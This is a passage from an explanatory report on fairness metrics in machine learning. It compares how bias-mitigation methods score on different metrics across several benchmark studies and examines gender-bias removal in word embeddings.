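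The published chart of correlations covers only two combinations of data set and algorithm, each with ten splits at various parameter settings. Friedler and colleagues also allow an error-rate measure to be either a comparison between groups or an average across them, and an average can hide the gap between groups completely. In the lending example, the original and the post-processed model both have an average true positive rate of 75%, although the first has a gap of 17 percentage points and the second has none. Such averages would naturally correlate with overall accuracy, and Friedler and colleagues did find that accuracy correlated with the error-rate measures of fairness.

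No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on all five data sets. Results also varied with how the data were split into training and test sets. When the aim was to treat men and women equally on the Adult data set, Zafar's method may have offered the best balance of accuracy and fairness, but its ratio of selection rates varied so much between splits that Friedler and colleagues thought it might be a less desirable choice.

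Later studies that tested more methods also found none that was best overall. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 methods from all three stages, and the best one beat the others in only 30% of cases. *FairSelect* (2026), which used simulated and clinical data, found that a method's effect depends strongly on the model, the data and the source of the bias.

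### Sorting 30 metrics into clusters

Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) took the idea of redundant metrics further in *Fair Enough*. One popular software toolkit offers 45 fairness metrics, but only 13 of the 60 recent papers they reviewed used more than five. They wanted to know whether the remaining metrics add anything.

They took 26 metrics that score a model's decisions and four that score only the data, and grouped them as follows:

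1. On each of seven data sets they trained an ordinary logistic regression, a logistic regression on reweighed data, and an in-processing method called Meta Fair Classifier. They left out post-processing because it corrects a biased model's output instead of producing an unbiased model.
2. They repeated this on 100 train-test splits and calculated every metric each time.
3. For each pair of metrics they calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is high when two metrics put the results in a similar order. They defined the distance between the metrics as 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation.
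4. They merged the closest metrics into clusters, then the closest clusters, and stopped at a distance of 0.57. Any stopping point between 0.49 and 0.64 would have given the same clusters.

The 26 metrics fell into seven clusters and the four data metrics into three.

| Cluster | Metrics in it |
|---|---|
| Group fairness | Gaps in selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate and false negative rate |
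| Misclassification, first cluster | Gaps in overall error rate and in false omission rate |
| Misclassification, second cluster | Gaps in false discovery rate (1 minus precision) |
| Differential fairness | Average of the absolute TPR and FPR gaps; a measure of how far the model amplifies bias in the data |
| Individual fairness | Indices of inequality between individuals |
| Between-group individual fairness | The same kind of index, calculated between groups |
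| Intermediate | Overall selection rate |

Demographic parity and equal opportunity are therefore in one cluster, and predictive parity is in another. Majumder and colleagues recommend deciding which kind of fairness matters and then testing one metric per cluster.

The clusters are looser than this advice suggests. Majumder and colleagues describe the distance between clusters as the average distance between their members, so a limit of 0.57 lets clusters merge when their metrics have an average correlation of only about 0.43. The average absolute gap is in a different cluster from the TPR and FPR gaps used to calculate it, probably because those gaps keep their sign. If a gap moves steadily from 10 points in men's favour to 10 points in women's, its signed value changes in one direction throughout, while its absolute value falls and then rises.

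Metrics in the same cluster can also lead to different conclusions about fairness. Majumder and colleagues count a difference as fair if it is within 0.1 of zero, and a ratio as fair if it is between 0.8 and 1.2. Selection rates of 20% and 12% are therefore fair by their difference (0.08) but unfair by their ratio (0.6). On the Student Performance dataset, six of the eight group-fairness metrics were within the fair range, and the other two, both ratios, were outside it.

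### What reweighing did to the clusters

Majumder and colleagues also report how each metric changed after mitigation. These are the median gaps before and after reweighing, where a negative gap in the first three columns means a lower rate for the disadvantaged group:

| Data set | Selection rate | TPR | FPR | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | −0.28 → −0.05 | −0.26 → 0.00 | −0.14 → −0.02 | 0.04 → 0.14 |
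| Heart Health | −0.37 → −0.29 | −0.12 → 0.13 | −0.19 → −0.13 | −0.09 → −0.01 |
| German Credit | −0.16 → 0.00 | −0.08 → 0.00 | −0.30 → 0.00 | 0.06 → 0.06 |

The first three columns belong to the group-fairness cluster. On COMPAS all three gaps nearly vanished, as the clustering would lead one to expect, but the gap in false discovery rates, and with it the gap in precision, tripled. This is the conflict from the lending example in real data. (One COMPAS figure is unreliable. The paper gives the original gap as 0.263 for true positive rates and 0.183 for false negative rates, though the two must be equal in size. Both fell to almost zero, so the direction of the change is clear.)

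On Heart Health, metrics from the same cluster moved in different directions. The gaps in selection rate and false positive rate shrank, while the gap in true positive rate changed sign and ended slightly larger. This may be partly noise, because the dataset has only 297 patients, with about 60 in each test set.

On German Credit, the metrics appear to agree perfectly because the reweighed model accepted about 96% of applicants. A model that accepts everybody has no gap in selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates, whatever its target, so this result gives little evidence of how the metrics relate in a model that a bank would want to use. The in-processing method also accepted practically everyone, and the difference and ratio of its false negative rates moved in opposite directions. The difference fell from 0.076 to 0.017 while the ratio rose from 3.4 to 11.4, which can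 happen because even a tiny difference between two rates close to zero can produce a large ratio.

Over all seven data sets, reweighing moved 106 of the 182 metric values towards their ideal, moved 59 away from it and left 17 unchanged. On the Titanic passenger data, 15 of the 26 metrics got worse. The paper's caption and text disagree about which column counts improved metrics and which counts worsened ones. The counts here follow the caption, which fits the paper's statement that most metrics improved. Majumder and colleagues conclude that no model can satisfy all the metrics at once.

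### Optimising one metric hard

Fairness metrics that are correlated may stop being correlated once a developer optimises one of them. Models trained on different random splits tend to differ in how lenient they are towards one group overall. A model that is more lenient towards men accepts more men who deserve it and more who don't, so the gaps in selection rate, TPR and FPR all grow together. An intervention that targets only the selection gap can change this relationship.

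The bank in the lending example could choose at random for each applicant between its original model and the one pre-processed for demographic parity. The more often it uses the pre-processed model, the stronger the intervention.

| Decisions by the pre-processed model | Selection gap | TPR gap | Equalised-odds violation | Precision gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
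| 40% | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The selection gap and the TPR gap fall together up to 40% (correlation +1), but from 60% on, one falls as the other rises (correlation −1). A researcher who tried only mild interventions would conclude that the two metrics are interchangeable.

The two metrics begin to disagree at the overshoot described earlier. Once the TPR gap has closed, a stronger intervention shrinks the selection gap further by approving Group A's repayers at a lower rate than Group B's.

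Anahideh, Nezami and Asudeh (2021), in *Finding Representative Group Fairness Metrics Using Correlation Estimations*, tested whether correlations between fairness metrics predict how an intervention on one metric affects the others. They trained 1,000 models on training sets that mixed the four combinations of group and outcome in random proportions, calculated the correlations between 16 metrics, and repeated this 30 times. Then they used exponentiated gradient to reduce unfairness on one metric and measured the others. Metrics that had correlated strongly with the target also improved, but others could get worse. On German Credit, equalised odds and predictive parity had a correlation of 0.02, and reducing the equalised-odds violation increased the gap in precision between groups.

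This supports a limited version of Friedler and colleagues' inference, in which the correlation comes from the same data and kind of model as the intervention. Anahideh and colleagues also argue that if two metrics have a correlation of r, an improvement of ε on one guarantees an improvement of r × ε on the other. But they assume that the metrics vary by equal amounts and that their relationship stays linear however far the developer pushes either metric. In the table above, the relationship between the selection gap and the TPR gap is V-shaped.

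Chen and colleagues provide a broader test, because they correlated the changes that interventions caused. They applied their 17 methods to eight prediction tasks and seven kinds of model, which gave 938 combinations after they left out two tasks that one method could not handle, and ran each combination 50 times. These are the correlations between the changes:

| Pair of metrics | Correlation | Task-model pairs with the same pattern |
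|---|---|---|
| Selection gap and average of TPR and FPR gaps | 0.87 | 55 of 56 |
| TPR gap and average of TPR and FPR gaps | 0.91 | 56 of 56 |
| Selection gap and TPR gap | 0.69 | 34 of 56 |
| Selection gap and gap in overall error rate | −0.15 | 10 of 56 |

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested eight methods on 32 tasks and again found positive correlations among the first three metrics. So Friedler and colleagues were right that many metrics tend to improve together, even across methods with different targets. But the gap in overall error rates tended to grow when the other gaps shrank.

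Two positively correlated metrics can still rank many pairs of results in opposite orders. If the changes follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, this happens for about one in four random pairs at a rank correlation of 0.69, and about one in six at 0.87. Reversals should be more frequent among methods with similar scores, which are the ones a ranking has to separate.

Chen and colleagues also ran reject option classification with different target metrics. This post-processing method changes decisions about people near the threshold, accepting those from the disadvantaged group and rejecting those from the advantaged one. When tuned to the selection gap, it had an average rank of 4 out of 17 on that gap and 8 on the TPR gap. When it was tuned to the TPR gap instead, its average rank worsened to 11 on the selection gap and improved to 7 on the TPR gap. Chen and colleagues found that methods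 designed to optimise a specific metric tended to have poor overall fairness. Islam and colleagues also found the effects on non-target metrics unpredictable.

### When metrics should agree

Some metrics must agree because of their definitions. The false negative rate is 1 minus the true positive rate, so the gaps in the two rates are always the same size, and closing one also closes the other. The strong correlation that Anahideh and colleagues report between these gaps is negative only because of the direction of subtraction, so it does not support their warning that reducing one gap will worsen the other. The correlation of 0.91 in Chen and colleagues' results also follows partly from the definitions, since the gap in true positive rates is one of the two terms in the average it is compared with.

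Other definitions guarantee agreement in only one direction. Eliminating the equalised-odds violation also eliminates the TPR gap, but eliminating the TPR gap alone can leave a large gap in false positive rates.

If two groups have the same base rate, a model that satisfies equalised odds also satisfies demographic parity and, as long as it accepts someone, predictive parity. If the base rates differ, the selection gap under equalised odds can't exceed the difference between them. That difference is large on Adult, where 31% of the men and 11% of the women have a high income, according to Chen and colleagues.

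Demographic parity does not guarantee equalised odds, even when base rates are equal. Suppose half of each group would repay a loan. If a bank accepts 80% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in one group, and 70% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in the other, it accepts 45% of each group. The selection rates match because the two error-rate gaps cancel out. For demographic parity to imply equalised odds, the model must also not favour one group among repayers and the other among defaulters.

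When neither the definitions of the fairness metrics nor the base rates guarantee that the metrics will agree, a developer has to measure their agreement for the specific model. Anahideh and colleagues found that correlations between metrics varied with the data set and the type of model, and were generally weaker for neural networks than for simpler models.

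## Eighteen fair classifiers scored on five fairness metrics

Friedler and colleagues' benchmark compared only four fair methods, none of which used post-processing. All four aimed at demographic parity, so the benchmark could not show how methods with different targets compare on the same metrics. Islam and colleagues made that comparison in 2022 with 13 methods from all three stages. Some methods have several versions, so they tested 18 classifiers in total. Seven target demographic parity, four target equalised odds, and four target causal notions of fairness. The other three target equal opportunity, equal false positive rates and predictive parity, respectively.

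Islam and colleagues tested the classifiers on Adult and German Credit, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and on COMPAS, with race as the sensitive attribute. The pre- and post-processing methods, which need a base model, all used logistic regression, while the in-processing methods trained their own models. The baseline was a plain logistic regression. Besides the five fairness metrics, they measured accuracy, precision, recall (the true positive rate) and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Arrows in their charts mark the metric each method targets, so readers can see whether a method's high score is on that metric.

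### Individual discrimination and total causal effect

Three of the five fairness metrics are familiar: the ratio of selection rates, the gap in true positive rates, and the gap in true negative rates, which is always the same size as the gap in false positive rates. The other two are based on what would happen if a person belonged to the other group.

Individual discrimination is the share of people who would get a different decision if only their sensitive attribute changed. In Islam and colleagues' example of 12 university applicants, one rejected woman would have been admitted if she were a man with the same record. Nobody else's result would change, so individual discrimination is 1/12, or about 8%. A model that doesn't use the sensitive attribute gets a perfect score, even if it relies on other attributes that reveal a person's sex. Islam and colleagues therefore consider the metric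 too rigid.

Total causal effect also covers the consequences of belonging to a group. If sex influences which jobs people take, then changing a person's sex would change their likely job too. The metric compares the acceptance rate if everyone belonged to group 1 with the rate if everyone belonged to group 0:

TE = P(Ŷ=1 if S were set to 1) − P(Ŷ=1 if S were set to 0).

In the university example, four of six men and three of six women get in. Nothing in the example influences both sex and admission, so the total effect of sex on admission is the selection gap, 0.17. But men and women with the same test score who apply to the same department have the same chance of admission, and most of the effect comes from the choice of department.

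Such an indirect effect may or may not be unfair. On Adult, sex affects predicted income mainly through education, occupation and working hours, and Islam and colleagues point out that the differences between men and women in these attributes may themselves be a bias worth removing. Calculating the effect requires a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes influence which. They took theirs from earlier research, and a different graph could give different results.

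### The scores on Adult

Islam and colleagues rescaled all five metrics so that 1 means perfectly fair. These scores are averages over five splits of the Adult dataset. Most methods are named after their designers.

| Method (stage) | Target | Accuracy | Selection ratio | TPR | TNR | Individual | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
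| Reweighing (pre) | Demographic parity | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Feldman (pre) | Demographic parity | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Calmon (pre) | Demographic parity | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Zafar, fairness first (in) | Demographic parity | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Zafar, accuracy first (in) | Demographic parity | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
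| Thomas (in) | Demographic parity | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Reject option (post) | Demographic parity | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Zafar (in) | Equalised odds | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial debiasing (in) | Equalised odds | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Thomas (in) | Equalised odds | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
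| Hardt (post) | Equalised odds | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Kearns (in) | Equal false positive rates | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Pleiss (post) | Equal opportunity | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Celis (in) | Predictive parity | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Zhang-Wu, all paths (pre) | Causal | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
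| Zhang-Wu, direct path (pre) | Causal | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Salimi, satisfiability (pre) | Causal | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Salimi, factorisation (pre) | Causal | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

This report has not yet described some of these methods. Calmon's method changes features and outcomes as little as it can while weakening the link between outcome and group. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to guess people's group from the first model's decisions, and trains the first to make this guessing harder. Thomas's method returns a model only if a statistical test on separate data indicates that its unfairness will stay within a limit. Pleiss's method replaces a random selection of the predictions for the favoured group. The causal methods change recorded outcomes, or add and delete records, to remove the influence of the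 sensitive attribute.

Islam and colleagues report that every method improved the metric it targets. The table mostly supports this. All seven methods aimed at demographic parity raised the selection ratio from 0.27 to at least 0.74. The claim can't be checked for Celis, which targets predictive parity, because none of the five metrics measures it.

Hardt and colleagues' method is the exception. Its selection ratio rose to 0.97, but its scores for true positive and true negative rates barely differ from the baseline's. In the Adult dataset, 32% of men and 11% of women are high earners, so a model with this method's overall error rates that satisfied equalised odds would have a selection ratio of about 0.66. The scores are consistent with a model that overshot, favouring women among both high and low earners.

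Islam and colleagues called the effects on other metrics "unpredictable". Of the seven methods aimed at demographic parity, three made true positive rates more equal and four made them less equal. The three that helped were all pre-processing methods, but two of them, reweighing and Feldman's, identified only 21% of high earners, compared with 56% for the baseline. Accepting so few people limits how large the gap between groups can be.

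The methods that target a metric do not always score best on it either. Celis, which targets predictive parity, has the best selection ratio on Adult, and Hardt's method comes third. If demographic parity were the common metric, both would rank above six of the seven methods built for it. But Celis is only 72% accurate, which is worse than the roughly 75% a model would get by rejecting everyone, since about a quarter of the people in Adult have a high income.

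A more extreme case is the fairness-first version of Zafar's method on COMPAS, which scored at least 0.99 on all the metrics except total effect but had an accuracy of only 55%, against 68% for the baseline. Its precision and recall imply that it labelled more than 90% of defendants as low-risk.

### Why demographic parity costs more accuracy on Adult

On Adult, methods aimed at demographic parity lost more accuracy than those aimed at equalised odds, with averages of about 77% and 80% against the baseline's 84%. These groups contain different methods, so the difference could come from the methods instead of the targets. Three methods that can take either target provide a better comparison. (Exponentiated gradient is from an appendix to the study and is not among the 18.)

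| Method | Accuracy lost with demographic parity | Accuracy lost with equalised odds |
|---|---|---|
| Zafar, fairness first | 8 points | 2 points |
| Thomas | 12 points | 5 points |
| Exponentiated gradient | 4 points | 3 points |

Islam and colleagues attribute this to how fair the baseline already was on each metric. The ordinary logistic regression was fairly close to equalised odds, with scores of 0.91 and 0.92, but its selection ratio was 0.27. They suggest that methods aimed at demographic parity therefore have to move the boundary between acceptance and rejection much further. On COMPAS and German Credit, the baseline's scores varied less across metrics, and so did the accuracy losses.

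The contrast between 0.27 and 0.91 exaggerates the difference, because one score is a ratio and the other is 1 minus a difference. *FairRF* (d'Aloisio, Hort and colleagues, 2026) reports a selection gap of 0.19 for a logistic regression on Adult, which would be a score of 0.81 on the scale of the other metrics. That is still the worst of the three scores, but by much less.

The base rates explain the loss of accuracy more directly. When base rates differ, even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity. On Adult, it would select 32% of men and 11% of women. To equalize these rates, it would have to wrongly label another 21% of all women as high earners or reject men who do earn a high income. Real models already make errors and can shift some of them, so they may lose less accuracy.

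The results also depend on the settings. Zafar's method reaches a selection ratio of 0.95 with 76% accuracy when set to prioritize fairness, and 0.74 with 82% accuracy when set to limit the loss of accuracy. Islam and colleagues ran each version at one setting, so a method may be more accurate in the table only because it corrected less unfairness.

### Causal effects and individual decisions

The four causal methods improved total effect on all three data sets. Islam and colleagues report that non-causal methods often worsened it, especially the part that runs directly from the sensitive attribute to the decision. They conclude that such methods achieve statistical balance while increasing causal bias.

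Their averages for Adult support this claim only weakly. Of the 14 non-causal methods, 12 improved total effect and two, Kearns's and Zafar's equalised-odds version, made it worse. Only Hardt's method worsened the direct effect. Several methods aimed at demographic parity scored 0.96 to 0.99 on total effect, higher than all the causal methods. This is probably because total effect is closely related to the selection gap, as in the university example, so reducing one tends to reduce the other. The causal methods have narrower aims, such as removing only the direct effect. Reweighing also improved total effect on COMPAS, from 0.73 to 0.78. The claim may hold better for German Credit or for particular splits of the data, but it is not a general rule.

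The stages differ more clearly on individual discrimination. With Hardt's method, 35% of people in Adult would get a different decision if only their sex changed, compared with 7% for the baseline. This happens because the method treats equal predictions differently depending on group. Its random decisions, which can differ for two identical people, may also contribute. Feldman's and Zafar's methods score perfectly because they discard the sensitive attribute. Reweighing scored 1.00 on Adult but only 0.74 on COMPAS, where the baseline scored 0.90.

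### Accuracy after post-processing, and errors in the data

Post-processing methods were on average 2–5% less accurate than pre- and in-processing methods with the same target. Islam and colleagues attribute this to post-processing acting late, when it can no longer use most of what is known about each person. The evidence is thin because they tested only three post-processing methods. On the Adult dataset, reject option classification was on average about one point less accurate than competing methods, and Hardt's method was about two points less accurate. Researchers later compared 11,000 models on equalised odds to examine whether the deficit is real.

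Post-processing did have the advantage of being less sensitive to the choice of base model. When Islam and colleagues paired the pre- and post-processing methods with five base models on the Adult dataset, post-processing results varied only slightly, but pre-processing results varied a good deal. A ranking based on logistic regression may therefore not hold for other models.

They also added errors to the COMPAS training data, for instance by swapping people's ages with their numbers of prior convictions. The errors affected half of the African-American defendants and 10% of the others. Pre- and in-processing methods that target selection rates generally stayed within 5% of their earlier score on that target, while those that target error rates lost 8–20% on theirs. A comparison on clean data can therefore overstate how well methods aimed at equalised odds will work if the real data are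 poor. Post-processing was largely unaffected by errors in age and convictions, but its target scores fell by 5–10% when missing race and outcome values had to be filled in.

### A different winner for each metric

Results for more recent methods still depend on the metric. In January 2026 d'Aloisio and colleagues compared their own method, FairRF, with five others. FairRF switches some people's sensitive attribute in the data, for example from male to female, and trains random forests on the altered data. It then searches for the settings and the share of switched records that give the best combinations of accuracy and selection gap.

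They used five data sets, which gave eight combinations of data set and sensitive attribute, and ran every method on the same 20 splits. They paired each fairness metric with a measure of predictive quality, such as accuracy, and counted how often each method's results were on the Pareto frontier. The paper's abbreviations are in brackets.

| Fairness metric | What it measures | Method most often on the frontier |
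|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference (SPD) | Gap in selection rates | Reweighing (RW) with logistic regression (LR) |
| Average odds difference (AOD) | Average of the TPR and FPR gaps | Equalised-odds post-processing (EOP) with random forests (RF) |
| Equal opportunity difference (EOD) | Gap in true positive rates | No clear winner |

Both winners came first on the metric closest to their target. The match is imperfect for the post-processing method because the average odds difference averages two signed gaps, so a gap in men's favour can cancel one in women's. A model can also be on the frontier without being fair, because high accuracy can put it there despite a large gap.

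d'Aloisio and colleagues conclude that FairRF beats the other methods on all three fairness metrics when predictive quality means accuracy or the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes all four kinds of right and wrong decision into account. They were testing a method they had designed, and they had tuned it on one of the three metrics. Its advantage over ordinary models was largest on that metric. It was significantly better in 85% of comparisons on the selection gap, 75% on average odds and 66% on true positive rates. On Adult with sex as the sensitive attribute, it had a smaller selection gap than an ordinary random forest (0.164 against 0.191) but a slightly larger gap in true positive rates (0.094 against 0.080), though the second difference is within the variation between runs.

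### Counting how many metrics a method satisfies

If the best method depends on the metric, a researcher could score every method on many metrics and rank the methods by how many metrics they satisfy. Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi (2026) did this with health data in *FAIR-CARE*. They applied 12 methods to six kinds of model and seven data sets, on topics such as diabetes, strokes and survival after a heart attack, and calculated 11 fairness metrics. They argue that metrics can conflict and depend on context, so a study with only two or three may miss important effects.

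They count a metric as satisfied if the gap between groups is below 0.15. They also repeat the test with ratios, rescaling each ratio v to (v − 1)/(v + 1). The same limit then accepts ratios between about 0.74 and 1.35, which is more lenient than the four-fifths rule.

Within their own stages, optimised pre-processing (Calmon's method under another name), prejudice remover (Kamishima's fairness penalty) and equalised-odds post-processing each satisfied the most metrics on most of the data. The best methods on individual metrics varied more. These are the results for data sets with unbalanced groups and outcomes. Where a slash separates two methods, the first did best on ratios and the second on differences.

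| Metric | Pre-processing | In-processing | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Optimised pre-processing | Exponentiated gradient | Equalised-odds post-processing |
| Equal opportunity | Learning fair representations | Exponentiated gradient | Reject option / equalised-odds post-processing |
| Equalised odds | Optimised pre-processing / learning fair representations | Prejudice remover / exponentiated gradient | Threshold optimiser / calibrated equalised odds |
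| Predictive parity | Optimised pre-processing | No intervention | Calibrated equalised odds |

(In this study the abbreviations EOP and EOD stand for equal opportunity and equalised odds, not for what they mean in FairRF.)

Equalised-odds post-processing had the most wins overall among post-processing methods, but it did not win on equalised odds itself. For predictive parity, no in-processing method did better than leaving the model unchanged, as with the bank's interventions in the lending example. But most of the differences behind these wins were not statistically significant, so another sample might produce different winners.

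Criscuolo and colleagues did not give every method the same data. Optimised pre-processing ran poorly on larger data sets, so they gave it only the five attributes most strongly correlated with the outcome. They also reduced the data for the method called learning fair representations and tuned it, but left most other methods at their default settings. Some of the differences in scores may therefore come from the data and not from the methods.

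### What a reader gains and loses without a fixed metric

Using many metrics can reveal side effects that a single metric would miss, such as the widening gap in precision when a bank equalises error rates. It also stops researchers from so easily reporting only the metric on which their method does well. A hospital concerned with missed diagnoses can look up the true positive rate, and an employer can look up selection rates in the same results. Some models turn out to need no intervention. On the most balanced data set in FAIR-CARE, which concerns diabetes patients in US hospitals, ordinary models already satisfied at least 9 of the 11 metrics.

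Ranking methods by how many metrics they satisfy gives each metric the same weight, even though the metrics overlap. The list in FAIR-CARE includes equalised odds as well as its two components, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates. A method that equalises both error rates therefore gets three points, while one that equalises selection rates may get only one. Majumder and colleagues' clusters of correlated metrics suggest further double counting. The choice of metrics still decides the ranking, but this is harder to see than when a researcher names one metric and defends it.

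A count also ignores the size of a gap. A method gets no point for cutting a gap from 0.50 to 0.16 but gets one for cutting it from 0.16 to 0.14. When an outcome is rare, some metrics are almost impossible to fail. One FAIR-CARE metric compares the share of each whole group that the model wrongly labels negative. In the heart-attack data, about 12% of the women and 6% of the men died, so these shares cannot differ by more than about 0.12. Every model therefore passes this test on differences, even one that predicts no deaths.

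On the same data, optimised pre-processing raised the number of satisfied metrics to 9, from between 4 and 6. It also reduced one model's recall from 96% to 36%, so the model missed nearly two-thirds of the deaths. Accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%, because most patients survived.

When base rates differ, no realistic model can satisfy all 11 metrics, so someone must decide which failures are acceptable. Criscuolo and colleagues advise users to identify the metrics that match the ethical priorities of their field before they assess a model. Researchers can then rank methods on one metric chosen in advance and report the others as side effects. This keeps most of the benefit of a wide set of metrics without weighting them all equally.

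## Gender bias in text: methods that pass their own test and fail another

Choosing a metric in advance helps less if the method and the metric share a definition of bias, because the method then passes almost automatically. This has happened at least twice in research on gender bias in text, once with word embeddings and once with classifiers of biographies and online comments.

### Subtracting a gender direction

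A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, or a point in space. A training algorithm sets the numbers according to which words occur together in a large body of text, so words with similar meanings end up close together. The steps between words also carry meaning, so the step from "man" to "woman" is about the same as the step from "king" to "queen". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that the step from "man" to "woman" is also about the same as the step from "computer programmer" to "homemaker" in a popular embedding trained on Google News.

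To measure this bias, they took ten pairs of words such as she–he and mother–father and calculated the main direction in which the pairs differ. Call this gender direction g. If g and the word's vector w both have length 1, the product w·g, known as the word's projection on g, shows how strongly the word leans towards one gender. Direct bias, in its simplest form, is the average size of the projection over a set N of words that should be neutral:

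direct bias = (1/|N|) Σ |w·g|.

For 327 occupations it came to 0.08. Their main method, hard debiasing, then changes the embedding in two steps:

1. Neutralise: subtract from each neutral word its component along g, (w·g)g, and rescale the result to length 1.
2. Equalise: adjust pairs such as grandmother and grandfather until they differ only along g. A neutral word such as "babysit" is then equally close to both.

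After the first step, w·g is zero for every neutral word, so direct bias is zero whatever the text contained. The score confirms that the subtraction worked but doesn't measure other forms of bias.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also asked people to judge the result. A program listed the 150 word pairs that best matched she–he as analogies, and ten crowd workers rated each pair. The share of pairs that a majority of raters considered stereotyped fell from 19% before debiasing to 6% afterwards. This test is not fully independent of the debiasing method, because the program scores a pair by how closely the step between its two words parallels the step from "he" to "she". If she–he is among the equalised pairs, that step lies entirely along g, where neutralised words have no component, so any two neutralised words score zero. Pairs such as nurse–surgeon therefore had to drop off the list.

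"Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?" also describes how bias could survive in the distances between gender-neutral words. In the original embedding, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because both "receptionist" and "softball" have female associations. After debiasing, "infielder" and "major leaguer" moved up among the occupations nearest to "softball" and "receptionist" moved down, though "bookkeeper" stayed in the top five. The paper describes such examples as promising but had no true values to compare with its measurements of this indirect bias.

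### Clusters, neighbours and a classifier

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured the gender bias that remained in word embeddings after hard debiasing and in those trained with GN-GloVe. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced GN-GloVe in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*. It adds two terms to the training objective of GloVe, a standard embedding. One pushes words that are male or female by definition towards opposite ends of the last coordinate, which a developer can drop after training. The other penalises neutral words for their squared projection on a gender direction in the remaining coordinates, so GN-GloVe, like hard debiasing, targets that projection.

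Gonen and Goldberg first removed words such as "mother" and "queen", which are gendered by definition. They used the original projections to decide which of the remaining words leaned male or female, and ran these tests:

- An algorithm sorted the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two clusters without knowing which were which.
- A classifier learned to tell male from female words on 1,000 examples and then labelled 4,000 others.
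- For each word, they counted the male words among its nearest neighbours and correlated the count with the word's original bias. They repeated this for occupations alone.

| Test | Hard debiasing, before → after | Ordinary GloVe → GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.74 → 0.69 | 0.77 → 0.74 |
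| Correlation with neighbours, occupations | 0.75 → 0.61 | 0.82 → 0.79 |

If no gender information were left, the clusters and the classifier would be right about half the time. Gonen and Goldberg also used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks whether, for example, female names are closer to words about family and male names to words about careers. The associations remained statistically significant in all three versions of the test for both methods.

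Much of the bias survived because the gender direction g can account for only a small part of the similarity between two words. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" each have a projection of 0.3 on g and a similarity of 0.5, on a scale where identical words score 1. The gender direction contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of that similarity. Removing it and rescaling gives (0.5 − 0.09)/0.91 = 0.45, so the words remain close neighbours. If their similarity had been 0.12, it would have fallen to 0.03. Hard debiasing can therefore break a weak link, such as the one between "receptionist" and "softball", while leaving groups of similar words together.

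These tests partly detect ordinary meaning. The words with the strongest female bias included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-biased included "rookie" and "training camp". A useful embedding should keep sports terms together and away from words about babies, and an algorithm that separates the two topics will also score well at separating words by gender bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made a similar point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean male but belong together for other reasons. The 92.5% therefore reflects more than stereotyping. Gonen and Goldberg are more concerned about how developers use embeddings. A résumé classifier could learn to prefer men from words that merely tend to appear in men's résumés, and their results show that debiased embeddings still provide such cues.

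Removing the projection did help in one application, a system that Zhao and colleagues trained to decide which person a pronoun refers to. With ordinary GloVe vectors, the system scored 76.2 on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and 46.0 on sentences that contradict them. Hard debiasing reduced this 30.2-point gap to 15.7, and GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate reduced it to 16.1. A method aimed at the projection should do well here, because linking "he" or "she" to an occupation is close to what the projection measures.

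For other applications, bias measured in the embedding is a poor guide to bias in the application. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found that WEAT scores usually did not correlate with differences in how well applications worked for different groups. A later reanalysis, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), made the embedding and application metrics measure the same bias, for instance by using the same lists of male and female jobs. It concluded that embedding metrics can be trusted in some settings but not others.

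### Erasing gender more thoroughly

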